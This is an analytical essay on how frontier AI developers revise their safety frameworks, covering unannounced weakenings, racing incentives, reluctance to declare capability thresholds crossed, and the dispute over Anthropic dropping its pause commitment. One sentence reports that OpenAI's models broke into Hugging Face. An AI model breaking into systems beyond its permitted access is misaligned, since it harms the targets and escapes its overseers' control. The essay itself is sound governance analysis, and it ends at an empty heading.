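Zhu thinks that listing more items matters more, since accounts with more items tended to have lower strict rates. The rank correlation was −0.58, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is no relationship. But when Zhu divided the number of items by the number of changes they had to cover, the correlation weakened to −0.13. Microsoft and Google each listed six items, but their strict rates were 86% and 48%, respectively. The content of each item probably matters as much as the number of items.

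### Are weakenings harder to see?

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings and 62% of new commitments. If direction made no difference, Zhu's test would give a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the test treats every change as independent. The same people usually describe all the changes in a revision, so the result is less certain than it looks.

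The gap almost disappears on the lenient reading, which counts a change as silent only if the developer left it out altogether. By that measure, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings were silent. Developers partly announced 37% of weakenings but only 22% of strengthenings, meaning they mentioned the commitment without making clear that it had become weaker or stronger.

That is still a problem for readers, but the evidence for it comes from the least reliable part of the coding. When other Claude models recoded a sample, nearly all their disagreements with Zhu about visibility were over whether a change was announced or partly announced.

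Weakenings had a higher strict rate than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. In four of those seven, though, the developer had strengthened four commitments or fewer, so coding just one of them differently could have reversed the result for that revision.

### Changes readers had to find themselves

OpenAI added a footnote to version 2 of its framework about models it makes from an existing model, for example by distilling it (training a smaller model on its answers), fine-tuning it (training it further, often for a particular purpose) or quantizing it (storing its weights less precisely to save memory). If the original model did not reach the High threshold, the new one "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless OpenAI has reason to believe it is significantly more capable.

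OpenAI didn't list this footnote in its changelog, and Zhu uses it as a model example of a silent weakening. According to Fortune (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noticed that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models and accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". But he was "overall happy" to see the framework updated.

The exemption makes sense for quantized models, which are usually no more capable than the originals. It is riskier for fine-tuned models. Extra training on virology could make a model more useful to someone building a weapon, and OpenAI might discover this only by running the tests that the footnote lets it skip. The framework still covers distilled models and minor updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But anyone who relied on the changelog would not have known about the exemption.

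OpenAI was more open about other changes. It said it would "deprioritize safety drills" and handle persuasion elsewhere. Some of its other items are harder to interpret. For example, it announced that it was removing the "Low" and "Medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work, although Medium had been the highest level at which the Beta version allowed a release.

OpenAI also described its new clause on rivals as an approach for "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another developer releases a dangerous system, but it didn't mention in that item that the clause lets it lower its own safeguards. Zhu treats the clause as a model example of an announced weakening, which seems generous. If other coding decisions were equally generous, the true strict rate would be higher than 64%.

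Anthropic is the only developer that publishes redlines, but it published none for version 3.0, the policy's largest revision. In April 2026 it promised to log all further changes both on its policy page and in the policy's changelog.

The omission has a practical reason. Anthropic called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite", and a redline of a rewrite mostly shows old paragraphs crossed out and new ones inserted. A table matching each old commitment with its replacement would have been more useful, and Zhu had to build something similar for the analysis.

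Anthropic explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments, but it did not mention that it had also dropped a promise to maintain a list of abilities that might need safeguards stronger than ASL-2. It also did not say that the closest remaining text to its security audit plans was now in the compliance framework.

An earlier omission may have had larger effects. In version 2.0, Anthropic put interim measures ahead of its original promise to pause, and Zhu found nothing in the company's account that identified this change. This omission may help explain why, in 2026, many readers still believed that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause.

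On its policy page, Anthropic described two clarifications in version 3.1 and some "smaller edits for style and clarity". Without the redline, readers would have missed one of the five material changes and learned only the general subject of another. The missed change concerned which models Anthropic compares an internal model with when deciding whether a Risk Report must cover it.

### New text under an old version number

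When Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework in March 2025, it deleted the words "match or" from the description of the models the framework covered. The framework had applied to models that matched or exceeded the abilities of the most advanced existing ones, but after the edit it applied only to models that exceeded them. Meta could therefore argue that a model only as good as its rivals' was outside the framework.

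Meta also changed "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario" in the trigger for its rule against release. Zhu considered only these two edits material in the nine files that developers had replaced without a new version label. In a more typical case, the start-up Magic updated the benchmark scores it had used to explain one of its thresholds but did not change the threshold.

The silent revision rate compares only labelled versions, so it doesn't include such replacements. To tell the copies apart, Zhu recorded each file's digital fingerprint, a string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a comma.

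### Divided attention or keeping up appearances

Zhu considers two explanations for the gaps in developers' accounts, both from the study of organisations. One is divided attention, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called "structural secrecy" and used to explain why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger despite warning signs. When an organisation divides its work among specialists, nobody sees how all the small departures from the rules add up. In the same way, the people who write a changelog may remember the main themes of a revision but overlook individual commitments that changed.

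The other explanation is that organisations try to look good to outsiders. A developer may describe its new commitments in detail and be vaguer about the ones it has loosened, even if nobody decides to hide anything. Zhu points out that the writers may just be enthusiastic about the new parts.

Divided attention would explain why developers so often mention a subject without listing the changes to it, but not why weakenings are harder to see than strengthenings. Zhu therefore thinks this difference fits the second explanation better.

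The evidence for that view is fairly thin. The size of the gap is in doubt, and developers openly announced some of their most embarrassing changes, including Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment and Meta's new rule for high-risk models. xAI also strengthened 23 commitments and added 22 without announcing any of them, though doing so would probably have improved its image.

On the other hand, readers would probably have found the most famous changes anyway, so a company that cared about its image had good reason to explain them before readers did. Google announced eight of the ten strengthenings in version 3.1 but none of the six weakenings, which is also hard to explain by inattention alone.

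Researchers could test the two explanations by grading each change for importance before looking at the developer's account. If writers omit changes because their attention is divided, they would mostly miss minor ones, whether those weaken or strengthen the framework. If they omit changes to protect appearances, they would leave out important weakenings more often than equally important strengthenings. Zhu gives every change the same weight, so the existing results can't show which explanation is right.

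Anthropic's redlined revisions offer another test, because its staff could consult a complete list of edits when they described those versions. Inattention would therefore be a weaker excuse for leaving out a change that weakened the framework. Zhu has traced only one of the five revisions in full. Even if the others showed a pattern of such omissions, a company that publishes a redline alongside an incomplete summary is not trying hard to hide anything.

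Zhu proposes a legal duty for developers to list every material change and say whether it weakens or tightens the framework, which would help readers whatever the cause.

### Independent monitoring

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the nonprofit's Watchtower dashboard, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of them. According to Zhu, Watchtower also logs edits that the companies did not announce.

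Such a dashboard can alert people to an edit early enough for journalists and employees to ask the company about it while it is still news. Zhu's method is slower but produces figures that others can check, whereas Watchtower has no defined measure of how much goes unannounced and no test of whether two people would log the same edits. The Midas Project also openly criticizes the companies, calling the standards they write for themselves "largely inadequate". Its log is useful for finding changes, but readers should compare the texts before accepting its descriptions.

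Much of the work could be automated. Open Terms Archive has tracked the terms of popular generative AI services since September 2023, and now checks 122 documents from 40 services twice a day. These are mostly contracts with users rather than safety frameworks, but the same approach would work for the twelve frameworks and their companion documents. It would also preserve texts that developers later withdraw. Zhu had to get 14 files from the Internet Archive and could not find three known versions anywhere.

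Software can detect an edit but can't reliably judge its importance. It would have flagged the two words that Meta deleted from version 1.1, but someone would still have had to read the sentence to see that the framework no longer covered a class of models.

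## Why developers amend their frameworks

Readers can check a developer's stated reason for a revision against the facts, but they can't tell whether it was the real reason. Outsiders therefore infer other causes, mostly from the timing of revisions, and they can be wrong too. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which has explained its revisions at much greater length than its competitors have.

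Two explanations of Anthropic's version 3.0, which dropped the company's general promise to pause, appeared on the same day. In the official announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons: the evidence about its models' dangers was ambiguous, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and a company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky put more weight on design flaws in the old policy. He had been pushing for the change for about a year, and he denied that it came from a sudden realisation that strong regulation was unlikely.

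### Competition

Anthropic attributes the rewrite of its safety framework to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one stops to build safeguards while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine how fast the field moves, and the one that stopped loses its ability to do safety research.

In a simple example, two developers each decide whether to wait for better safeguards or proceed without them. The numbers are invented and represent how good each developer judges each outcome to be.

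| | Rival waits | Rival proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful developer waits** | 3 for each | 0 for the careful developer, 4 for the rival |
| **Careful developer proceeds** | 4 for the careful developer, 0 for the rival | 1 for each |

If the rival waits, the careful developer gets 4 by proceeding and 3 by waiting. If the rival proceeds, the careful developer gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by waiting. It does better by proceeding in both cases, and so does the rival, so they each get 1 when they could have had 3 if both had waited, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers would accept a deal to wait if each could check that the other was keeping to it.

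Karnofsky strongly denies that today's race looks like this. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would use a pause to catch up. In the example, suppose the rival values mutual waiting at only 0.5 because it would stay in second place. It would then prefer a race, which is worth 1, and would refuse even a deal that both sides could verify. Karnofsky also says he doesn't think of the race as a coordination problem, which is hard to reconcile with the company's own explanation.

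The disagreement affects how much Anthropic's remaining promises about competitors are worth. The company says it will delay a highly capable model if it has not contained the risk and all its competitors with such models have. In a prisoner's dilemma, that promise could help bring about a truce. If some rivals don't want a truce, the promise will rarely apply, and only regulation could change what those rivals do. But waiting alone is a bad choice in both cases, so both views support dropping a promise to wait alone.

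Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the argument depends on a forecast. GovAI considers the collective action problem real, but points out that the same logic should lead Anthropic to push harder for regulation than it appears to. Anthropic would also have commercial reasons to do what the argument supports, so the argument could be correct without being the company's main motive.

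GovAI worried that other companies would respond to Anthropic by loosening their own commitments. Four of them revised their frameworks between April and July 2026. By Zhu's count, Meta and Google DeepMind strengthened more existing commitments than they weakened, while xAI and Naver did the opposite. These revisions are too mixed to show that Anthropic caused a general loosening.

### An experiment on racing

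Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race where safe development is slower. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half.

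Unsafe also earned more points each round, with 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback grew with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

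Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90% maximum chose Unsafe about as often as those facing a 60% maximum, and players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The more interesting results came from unplanned analyses. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence about falling behind was weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this effect was statistically significant only in the analysis that accounted for players' first moves. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of a lead was to raise those odds.

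Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much less risk people would take without one. Fernández Domingos and Han also caution that the risk in their game fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone. They add that the link between one move and the next may not be causal. Two Unsafe players earned more per round than two Safe ones, so they had little reason to want a truce unless they feared a setback. In that respect, the game is closer to Karnofsky's account than to a prisoner's dilemma.

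The results make it more plausible that developers copy one another's risk-taking. But the results are only indirect evidence about safety frameworks, because the players chose actions and never wrote or revised a promise.

### The cost of safeguards

Anthropic described the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, but Karnofsky's account suggests they took a lot of work. Staff had to build classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling Claude used the same ones. He believes Anthropic would not have done this work without something like the policy, but he is much less sure that it was worth the effort.

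On security, the policy led Anthropic to focus on limiting how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal something as large as a model's weights. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it took attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats.

The next level would have been far harder to meet, since people generally understood it to require protecting the weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. As he describes it, staff could try measures that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that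 the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

RAND considers Security Level 5 currently impossible, but does not say the same of Level 4. Readers therefore have to rely on insiders to judge whether Level 4 is possible, and the insiders who know the work best also had the most to gain from dropping the requirement.

Karnofsky also argues that ambitious but achievable targets get more done than impossible ones. One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals fits this view. Anthropic was only moderately confident of matching its outside bug hunters when it set that goal, but it finished early. However, Karnofsky also counts the ASL-3 filters as a partial success, and Anthropic built those under a policy that threatened a halt. Both targets were achievable, so neither success shows whether removing the threat helped.

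### Reasons not to declare a threshold crossed

When crossing a threshold triggers a burdensome requirement, the company has an incentive to doubt that its model has crossed it. Under Anthropic's old policy, reaching the higher thresholds for weapons or automated research would have required the company to slow down or pause. Karnofsky says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. This admission from an insider deserves some weight, even though it also helped his case for the new policy.

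Anthropic's behaviour mostly fits the incentive argument. In May 2025, it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low, so it applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. That precaution was a manageable burden. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. In November 2026, nine months after removing the pause, it declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, based partly on a forecast. That declaration would have been much more burdensome under the old rules.

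There are other explanations for the timing. Anthropic's models had improved a lot by November, and the company made the declaration in a filing to investors, where leaving it out could have created legal trouble. Removing the pause also didn't make Anthropic especially quick to declare, since METR thought its July models might already have crossed the threshold.

Such an incentive matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Anthropic reports that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that the risk is low but doesn't show that it is high. Laboratory trials give better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

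METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) supports the claim that measurement is difficult. METR saw extensive private data, and found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine the evidence, so Anthropic can't have invented the ambiguity to suit itself. But to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't judge how ambiguous it was.

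### Anthropic's first-year review

The table shows the four shortfalls that Anthropic reported in its October 2024 review, and what it did about each.

| Shortfall | Response | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations finished three days after the three-month interval ended | Extended the interval to six months | The rule |
| New tests of autonomy replaced those named in the policy, without an amendment | Removed the ambiguity about whether this needed one | The rule |
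| Some tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several answers | Began tracking these gaps systematically | The conduct |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required sixfold buffer | Replaced the buffer with informal estimates | The rule |

Anthropic changed the rule in three of the four cases. This suggests that it fitted its rules to its conduct, but the pattern would look the same if it had found that the rules were bad and changed them, as a company should.

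Anthropic said it lengthened the interval between evaluations because testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods. The late round of testing gives this some support, because the teams used the delay to get better at drawing out the model's abilities. Rushed work might also explain why some tests left out basic techniques.

However, a three-day delay is weak evidence that assessments needed to be three months further apart. Anthropic could have allowed a short grace period, or kept quick quarterly checks and done a full assessment twice a year. Asking a model to reason step by step is also simple, so lack of time only partly excuses leaving it out.

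A fourfold increase in effective computing power would also trigger a full assessment, which limited the risk of the longer interval. The six-month limit mattered mainly for models that became more capable through later improvements, such as better tools or further training. Version 2.0 also added requirements, including reports that brought together all the evidence about a model's capabilities.

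Anthropic probably learned that it had been testing too hastily, but the remedy it chose also made it much less likely to repeat its lapse. The review included only the company's own judgement that the extra days had improved the late round. Evidence that the later tests were better would strengthen its case.

### Causes inferred mainly from timing

Critics sometimes suspect that a company drops promises shortly before it would have to keep them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises, about ASL-4. Two months earlier, in the changelog for version 2.1, Anthropic had announced that it would no longer promise to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, arguing that thresholds don't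 naturally fall into neat levels. The company also narrowed its rule on insiders eight days before it released Opus 4.

These dates are suspicious, but honest corrections would also cluster just before deadlines, because a company has most reason to study a rule closely when it is about to apply it. Anthropic openly explained the timing of version 3.0, saying it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. Karnofsky thought that waiting until the last possible moment would have sent a worse signal to other developers.

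There is little evidence so far that incidents cause revisions. Anthropic's changelog, which runs to July 2026, doesn't cite an incident as the reason for any revision. The best example is OpenAI's promise to change its framework, which it made a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had also just found that Astra might be Critical, so the break-in may not have been the only cause.

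New laws have clearly shaped the separate compliance documents. Zhu found that Anthropic's repeats the language on revisions in California's law almost word for word. The laws' effect on the main frameworks is less certain. Timing is the only evidence linking California's law to Meta's much longer framework, or the European Union's code to Google DeepMind's new category for manipulation. Anthropic says that voluntary policies, including its own, also helped to inform early AI laws.

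The case that stock-market listings prompted revisions is weaker still. A company preparing to sell shares might want to remove a promise that could stop it from selling its main product, because that promise would worry investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share offering to regulators, then filed publicly on 26 October 2026, eight months after version 3.0. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named law firms working on listings for both Anthropic and OpenAI. But none of these sources connects the listing to a revision, and Karnofsky had begun pushing for the new policy about a year before it came out.

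The filing shows that Anthropic's lawyers were thinking hard about risk. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the filing's risk factors section ran to almost 70,000 words, compared with under 16,000 in Meta's. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reported that Anthropic also warned that its stance on safety could cause trouble with governments. A listing could therefore make a company more careful about what it promises and more open about what might go wrong.

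### Which causes loosen and which tighten

Competition and the burden of compliance should both lead developers to loosen mainly the promises that are hard to keep. A rule that can stop a release gives rivals time to catch up, while a duty to publish a report usually doesn't. This would explain why Anthropic loosened its limits on training and release in the same revision that added regular Risk Reports. Competition can also lead developers to tighten their frameworks when good safeguards are easy to adopt, as with Anthropic's promise to try to match a competitor's better safeguards.

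Companies have an incentive to avoid declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. This should also lead them to loosen their frameworks, by raising the threshold or weakening the duty attached to it. They could instead let an independent body decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, which would tighten the framework. Incidents should mostly lead to tightening, since they reveal dangers that a company had underestimated.

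Difficulty measuring a model's risks could lead a developer to tighten its framework or to weaken it. When Anthropic couldn't tell how dangerous its models were, it applied stronger safeguards in 2025 and adopted a more flexible policy in 2026. Missing a commitment can likewise lead a company to relax a deadline or to put more people on the work. Laws add duties on the subjects they cover, but a developer that must by law follow its published framework also has a reason to promise less in it. A stock market listing could also encourage both stronger and weaker commitments.

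Zhu found that developers weakened existing commitments three times as often as they strengthened them. If doubt about measurement were the main cause of revisions, the two should be roughly balanced, because uncertainty doesn't favour either direction. Something else must explain the difference, most likely the burden of keeping commitments. Researchers could test this by checking whether the weakened commitments are mostly those that could delay a launch.

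## When loosening a commitment is legitimate

A commitment can be burdensome because it is badly designed or because it is working as intended. A developer that loosens a badly designed commitment may be correcting a mistake, but one that loosens a working commitment to escape the burden is letting down the people who relied on it.

A revision is legitimate if the developer has a reason that would persuade someone who cared only about safety, and if outsiders can see what changed in time to respond. Backsliding is a revision that frees the developer from a burden it had promised to bear, without such a reason or without open notice. A loosening can therefore be legitimate. A tightening can also be suspect if, for example, a company adds a strict promise while lawmakers are debating regulation and expects to drop it before it becomes a burden.

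The hardest case is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which dropped the company's general promise to pause. Some critics think Anthropic was right to drop the promise but still broke its word. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and said Anthropic should never have published it, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking promises. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him, largely agrees.

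Whether Anthropic should have kept the promise is therefore a separate question from whether it owes anything for dropping it. Someone who promises to help a friend move house and then has to take a child to hospital is right to break the promise, but still owes the friend a call.

### The right to revise

Anthropic's defenders point out that it always reserved the right to amend its policy. Karnofsky argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people should judge each change on its merits. He thinks it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but not hard to change every policy whatever the reason.

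But Anthropic's staff had described the policy as firmer than that. When a critic complained that it didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read it. Habryka says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers. According to thezvi, Hubinger now says he was explaining what the conditions were, and never claimed that they wouldn't change.

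Another employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more. He thought critics had taken Hubinger's comment out of context, but he agreed that much of the text of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments look far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and counted himself among those at fault.

People may have acted on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, claimed that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments' apparent firmness to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, and argue for voluntary rules when governments were more open to regulation. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, Thomas accepted that the policy had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, but disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped that if-then rules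 would become law. Karnofsky guessed that such claims were partly true, but was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about who promised what.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his November essay that many recruits had joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He didn't mention the promise to pause, but a company that benefits from such a promise when making it has already received something in return.

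Anthropic had the right to revise its policy, so changing it was not a breach, but people may still have been right to rely on what the staff told them. If Habryka's account is accurate, Anthropic withdrew an assurance that its employees had presented as firm, and most people would call that breaking a promise.

Outsiders also learned about the change late. Thomas said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025. That spring, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, both of which kept the promise to pause. Anthropic may not have decided on the change by then, since thezvi reports that the board approved the new policy only "very recently" before its release. Still, for about a year, only employees could take into account that the promise might change.

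### Whether the promise depended on rivals

Karnofsky says it was never part of the plan for responsible companies to slow down while their rivals carried on. METR's 2023 post introducing responsible scaling policies included an exception, which he quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer might continue if the risks from its rivals were unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies, such as pressing hard for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, because the evidence about danger can remain unclear for a long time.

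thezvi objects that Anthropic had phrased its own exit as an emergency measure. That exit depended on a rival's conduct, and Anthropic said that if it used the exit, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can be the first to cross a threshold. Someone who had read the footnote about rivals would therefore still have had reason to be surprised.

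Another objection is that a promise can influence what rivals do, so dropping it once they start to race defeats its purpose. A nuclear power's threat to retaliate, for instance, deters an attack only if others believe the country would retaliate even when doing so no longer helped. But the comparison fails because retaliation hurts the attacker, while a pause mainly hurts the company that pauses. A rival that expects Anthropic to stop whatever happens has little reason to stop too. It would have more reason if Anthropic promised to match others' restraint.

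A pause by one company might still influence governments. GovAI thinks it would have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted collective action, whereas a report that finds the risk unacceptable but justifies a release would not get the same reaction. Karnofsky expects people to see a pause on unclear evidence as crying wolf, though he can imagine circumstances in which pausing to sound the alarm would be the best option. His argument supports deciding when the situation arises, but it is less convincing as a reason to trust the company with the decision, since the pressure to continue will also be greatest then.

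A company that blames its rivals also takes on an obligation to try to change the situation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, So8res (2026) argues that anyone who builds superintelligence because others would build it anyway must do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*". In the spring, the commenter I.M.J. McInnis similarly complained that Anthropic treated political will as fixed while its chief executive kept dismissing a pause.

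Anthropic can support its claim that it wants collective restraint better now than it could in February. Amodei invited outside evaluators into the company and then, in November, proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI systems. But Anthropic made most of these efforts after it dropped the promise, and Amodei still rejects a pause.

### Three options, and some that were missing

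GovAI defends Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause by comparing three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind other developers. It could have kept the promise but used the exit it allowed instead of pausing, which would have given the company an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the promise, explained why, and added other measures. GovAI prefers the third option because it thinks honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow.

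Even thezvi accepts part of this, namely that if Anthropic was not going to keep the promise, announcing that in advance showed more integrity than breaking it silently later or rewriting the policy just before a release.

But Anthropic had more than three options. It could have moved the exit clause from a footnote to the main text and specified what evidence about rivals would trigger it. Readers would then have known that the promise was conditional, and the company would still have needed to show that the condition was met. GovAI suggests some additions that would have placed little burden on the company: minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals in the Roadmap, and board approval before the release of models above a certain capability. The comparison shows that openly replacing the commitment was better than pretending to keep it, but not that Anthropic needed to give up as much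 as it did.

Anthropic still has an incentive to understate added risk under the new policy, because it continues to assess marginal risk in its Risk Reports. The incentive is probably weaker now that less depends on the assessment.

A deeper problem is that a company largely controls whether it keeps its promises. If it could justify dropping a promise by predicting that it wouldn't keep it, no promise would constrain it. Ó hÉigeartaigh makes this point when he says that people need to be able to rely on commitments when the environment is unfavourable. Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who defended the new policy, acknowledged that the company had misjudged the future environment. That explains the mistake, but a company that asks people to trust its forecast should expect to lose some trust when the forecast is wrong.

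The loss of trust affects the new policy too. thezvi wants Anthropic to stop saying it is "committed" to doing things and say it is "intending" to do them. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" instead. This is more accurate because Anthropic can breach the current policy even though it can also change it. GovAI thinks Anthropic can rebuild trust only by following through.

### What new reporting can replace

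Anthropic added regular Risk Reports and a Roadmap of safety goals when it dropped the promise. Chris Painter of METR welcomed both but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment causes alarm. A threshold that halts work creates such a moment, while a report every few months might describe each small increase accurately without ever leading anyone to act.

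GovAI worried, more practically, that Anthropic would set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to redact. Anthropic argued that no well-established organisations existed to do broader outside reviews. GovAI replied that promising to work with such organisations would help create them. Anthropic has since moved in this direction by giving its trustees a say over reviewers and letting METR examine its reasoning on automated research.

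thezvi points out that the company can change the new policy at any time too. On paper, then, the promise to publish is no firmer than the promise to pause was. In practice it is probably safer, because publishing a report costs far less than stopping work. For the same reason, it is only a partial replacement. Outsiders now know more about the risks Anthropic takes, but if they think a risk is too high, the company no longer has a general rule that would stop it.

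### Calvin and Amodei

The argument resumed in October 2026, after someone leaked a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on 19 October that the company's response to critics of the bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei answered two days later with a long post on X.

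*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), goes through both sides' lists, including Calvin's nine reasons for doubting what kind of company Anthropic was. Two of the nine concern safety frameworks. According to Calvin, version 3.0 abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company couldn't give enough assurance about risk, and Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker compliance framework, with no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. The other seven ranged from deals for $500 billion in computing power to the leaked bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law.

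Amodei replied by listing nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially and made AI safer. They included support for California's safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also said Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but delayed their general release until June, when stronger protections against hacking were ready. In the meantime, only a small group working on cyber defence could use them. He wrote that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

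He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the bill and two of its public statements better. But according to Mowshowitz, he defended version 3.0 and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, which matters to anyone deciding how far to trust it without a promise. Mowshowitz agrees that the decisions involved sacrifices, but thinks other considerations forced several of them. The list doesn't rebut Calvin's point about version 3.0, though, because a company can make nine admirable decisions and still be wrong to drop a commitment. Flexibility alone is also a weak defence, since every loosening increases it and a promise to pause was supposed to limit it.

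The Mythos example complicates the company's case. If Anthropic had a lead of several months in February, it dropped its promise when keeping it would have been easiest. It then waited anyway. Amodei could reply that the wait shows the company didn't need the promise, and that a policy also has to work in years when the company has no lead.

### Five tests

The dispute suggests some questions that readers can ask about any loosening:

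- Did the developer make the change before the commitment began to bind? Otherwise it may be excusing a failure it has already committed or is about to commit.
- Did it list the change, so that people who relied on the old text could find out?
- Would its reason persuade someone with no stake in its sales, such as a public laboratory doing the same work?
- Did it add something of similar weight?
- Did anyone independent approve the change?

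The table applies the first four to changes at Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Change | Before it bound? | Listed? | Reason survives without the commercial interest? | Similar weight added? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer evaluation interval (2024) | No, after a missed deadline | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| OpenAI's removal of persuasion (2025) | Tests were already required, but no model had hit the release limit | Yes | Partly | Partly |
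| Anthropic's insider footnote (2025) | Yes, by eight days | Yes | Partly | No |
| Anthropic's dropped pause (2026) | Yes, by an unknown margin | Yes | Disputed | Partly |

No outside body is known to have approved any of the four. Anthropic consults its trustees about changes to its policy, but they have no veto.

The longer interval between tests looks legitimate, even though the change fails on timing. A public laboratory would also prefer careful tests every six months to rushed ones every three, at least if a large jump in computing power still triggered an earlier assessment.

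OpenAI had a reasonable argument for moving persuasion out of a framework about sudden catastrophes. But it also stopped testing models for persuasiveness before release, which that argument doesn't justify. A laboratory with no product to launch could have kept the tests in another document. Reclassifying persuasion was therefore legitimate, but OpenAI's replacement was too weak because it relied mostly on catching misuse after release.

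The insider footnote does well on the formal questions but is the least convincing of the four. Karnofsky gives Anthropic some support in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, where he says staff disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorised access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders at all. He considers the stricter goal unrealistic in the time the company had. But Anthropic largely controlled how much time it had because it chose when to release the model, and a public laboratory could have delayed release by six months if it needed to.

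The dropped pause is the hardest case to judge. Anthropic's argument about falling behind depends on the belief that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier. A nonprofit could make the same argument, so it doesn't depend on profit as such, but the insiders best placed to judge that belief also gain the most from holding it. Anthropic was right to say openly that it no longer intended to keep the promise. It has a weaker case for replacing a limit mainly with reports, and it still owed an admission to the people its staff had encouraged to rely on the limit. Karnofsky came close to making one when he wrote that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

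### Where the tests conflict

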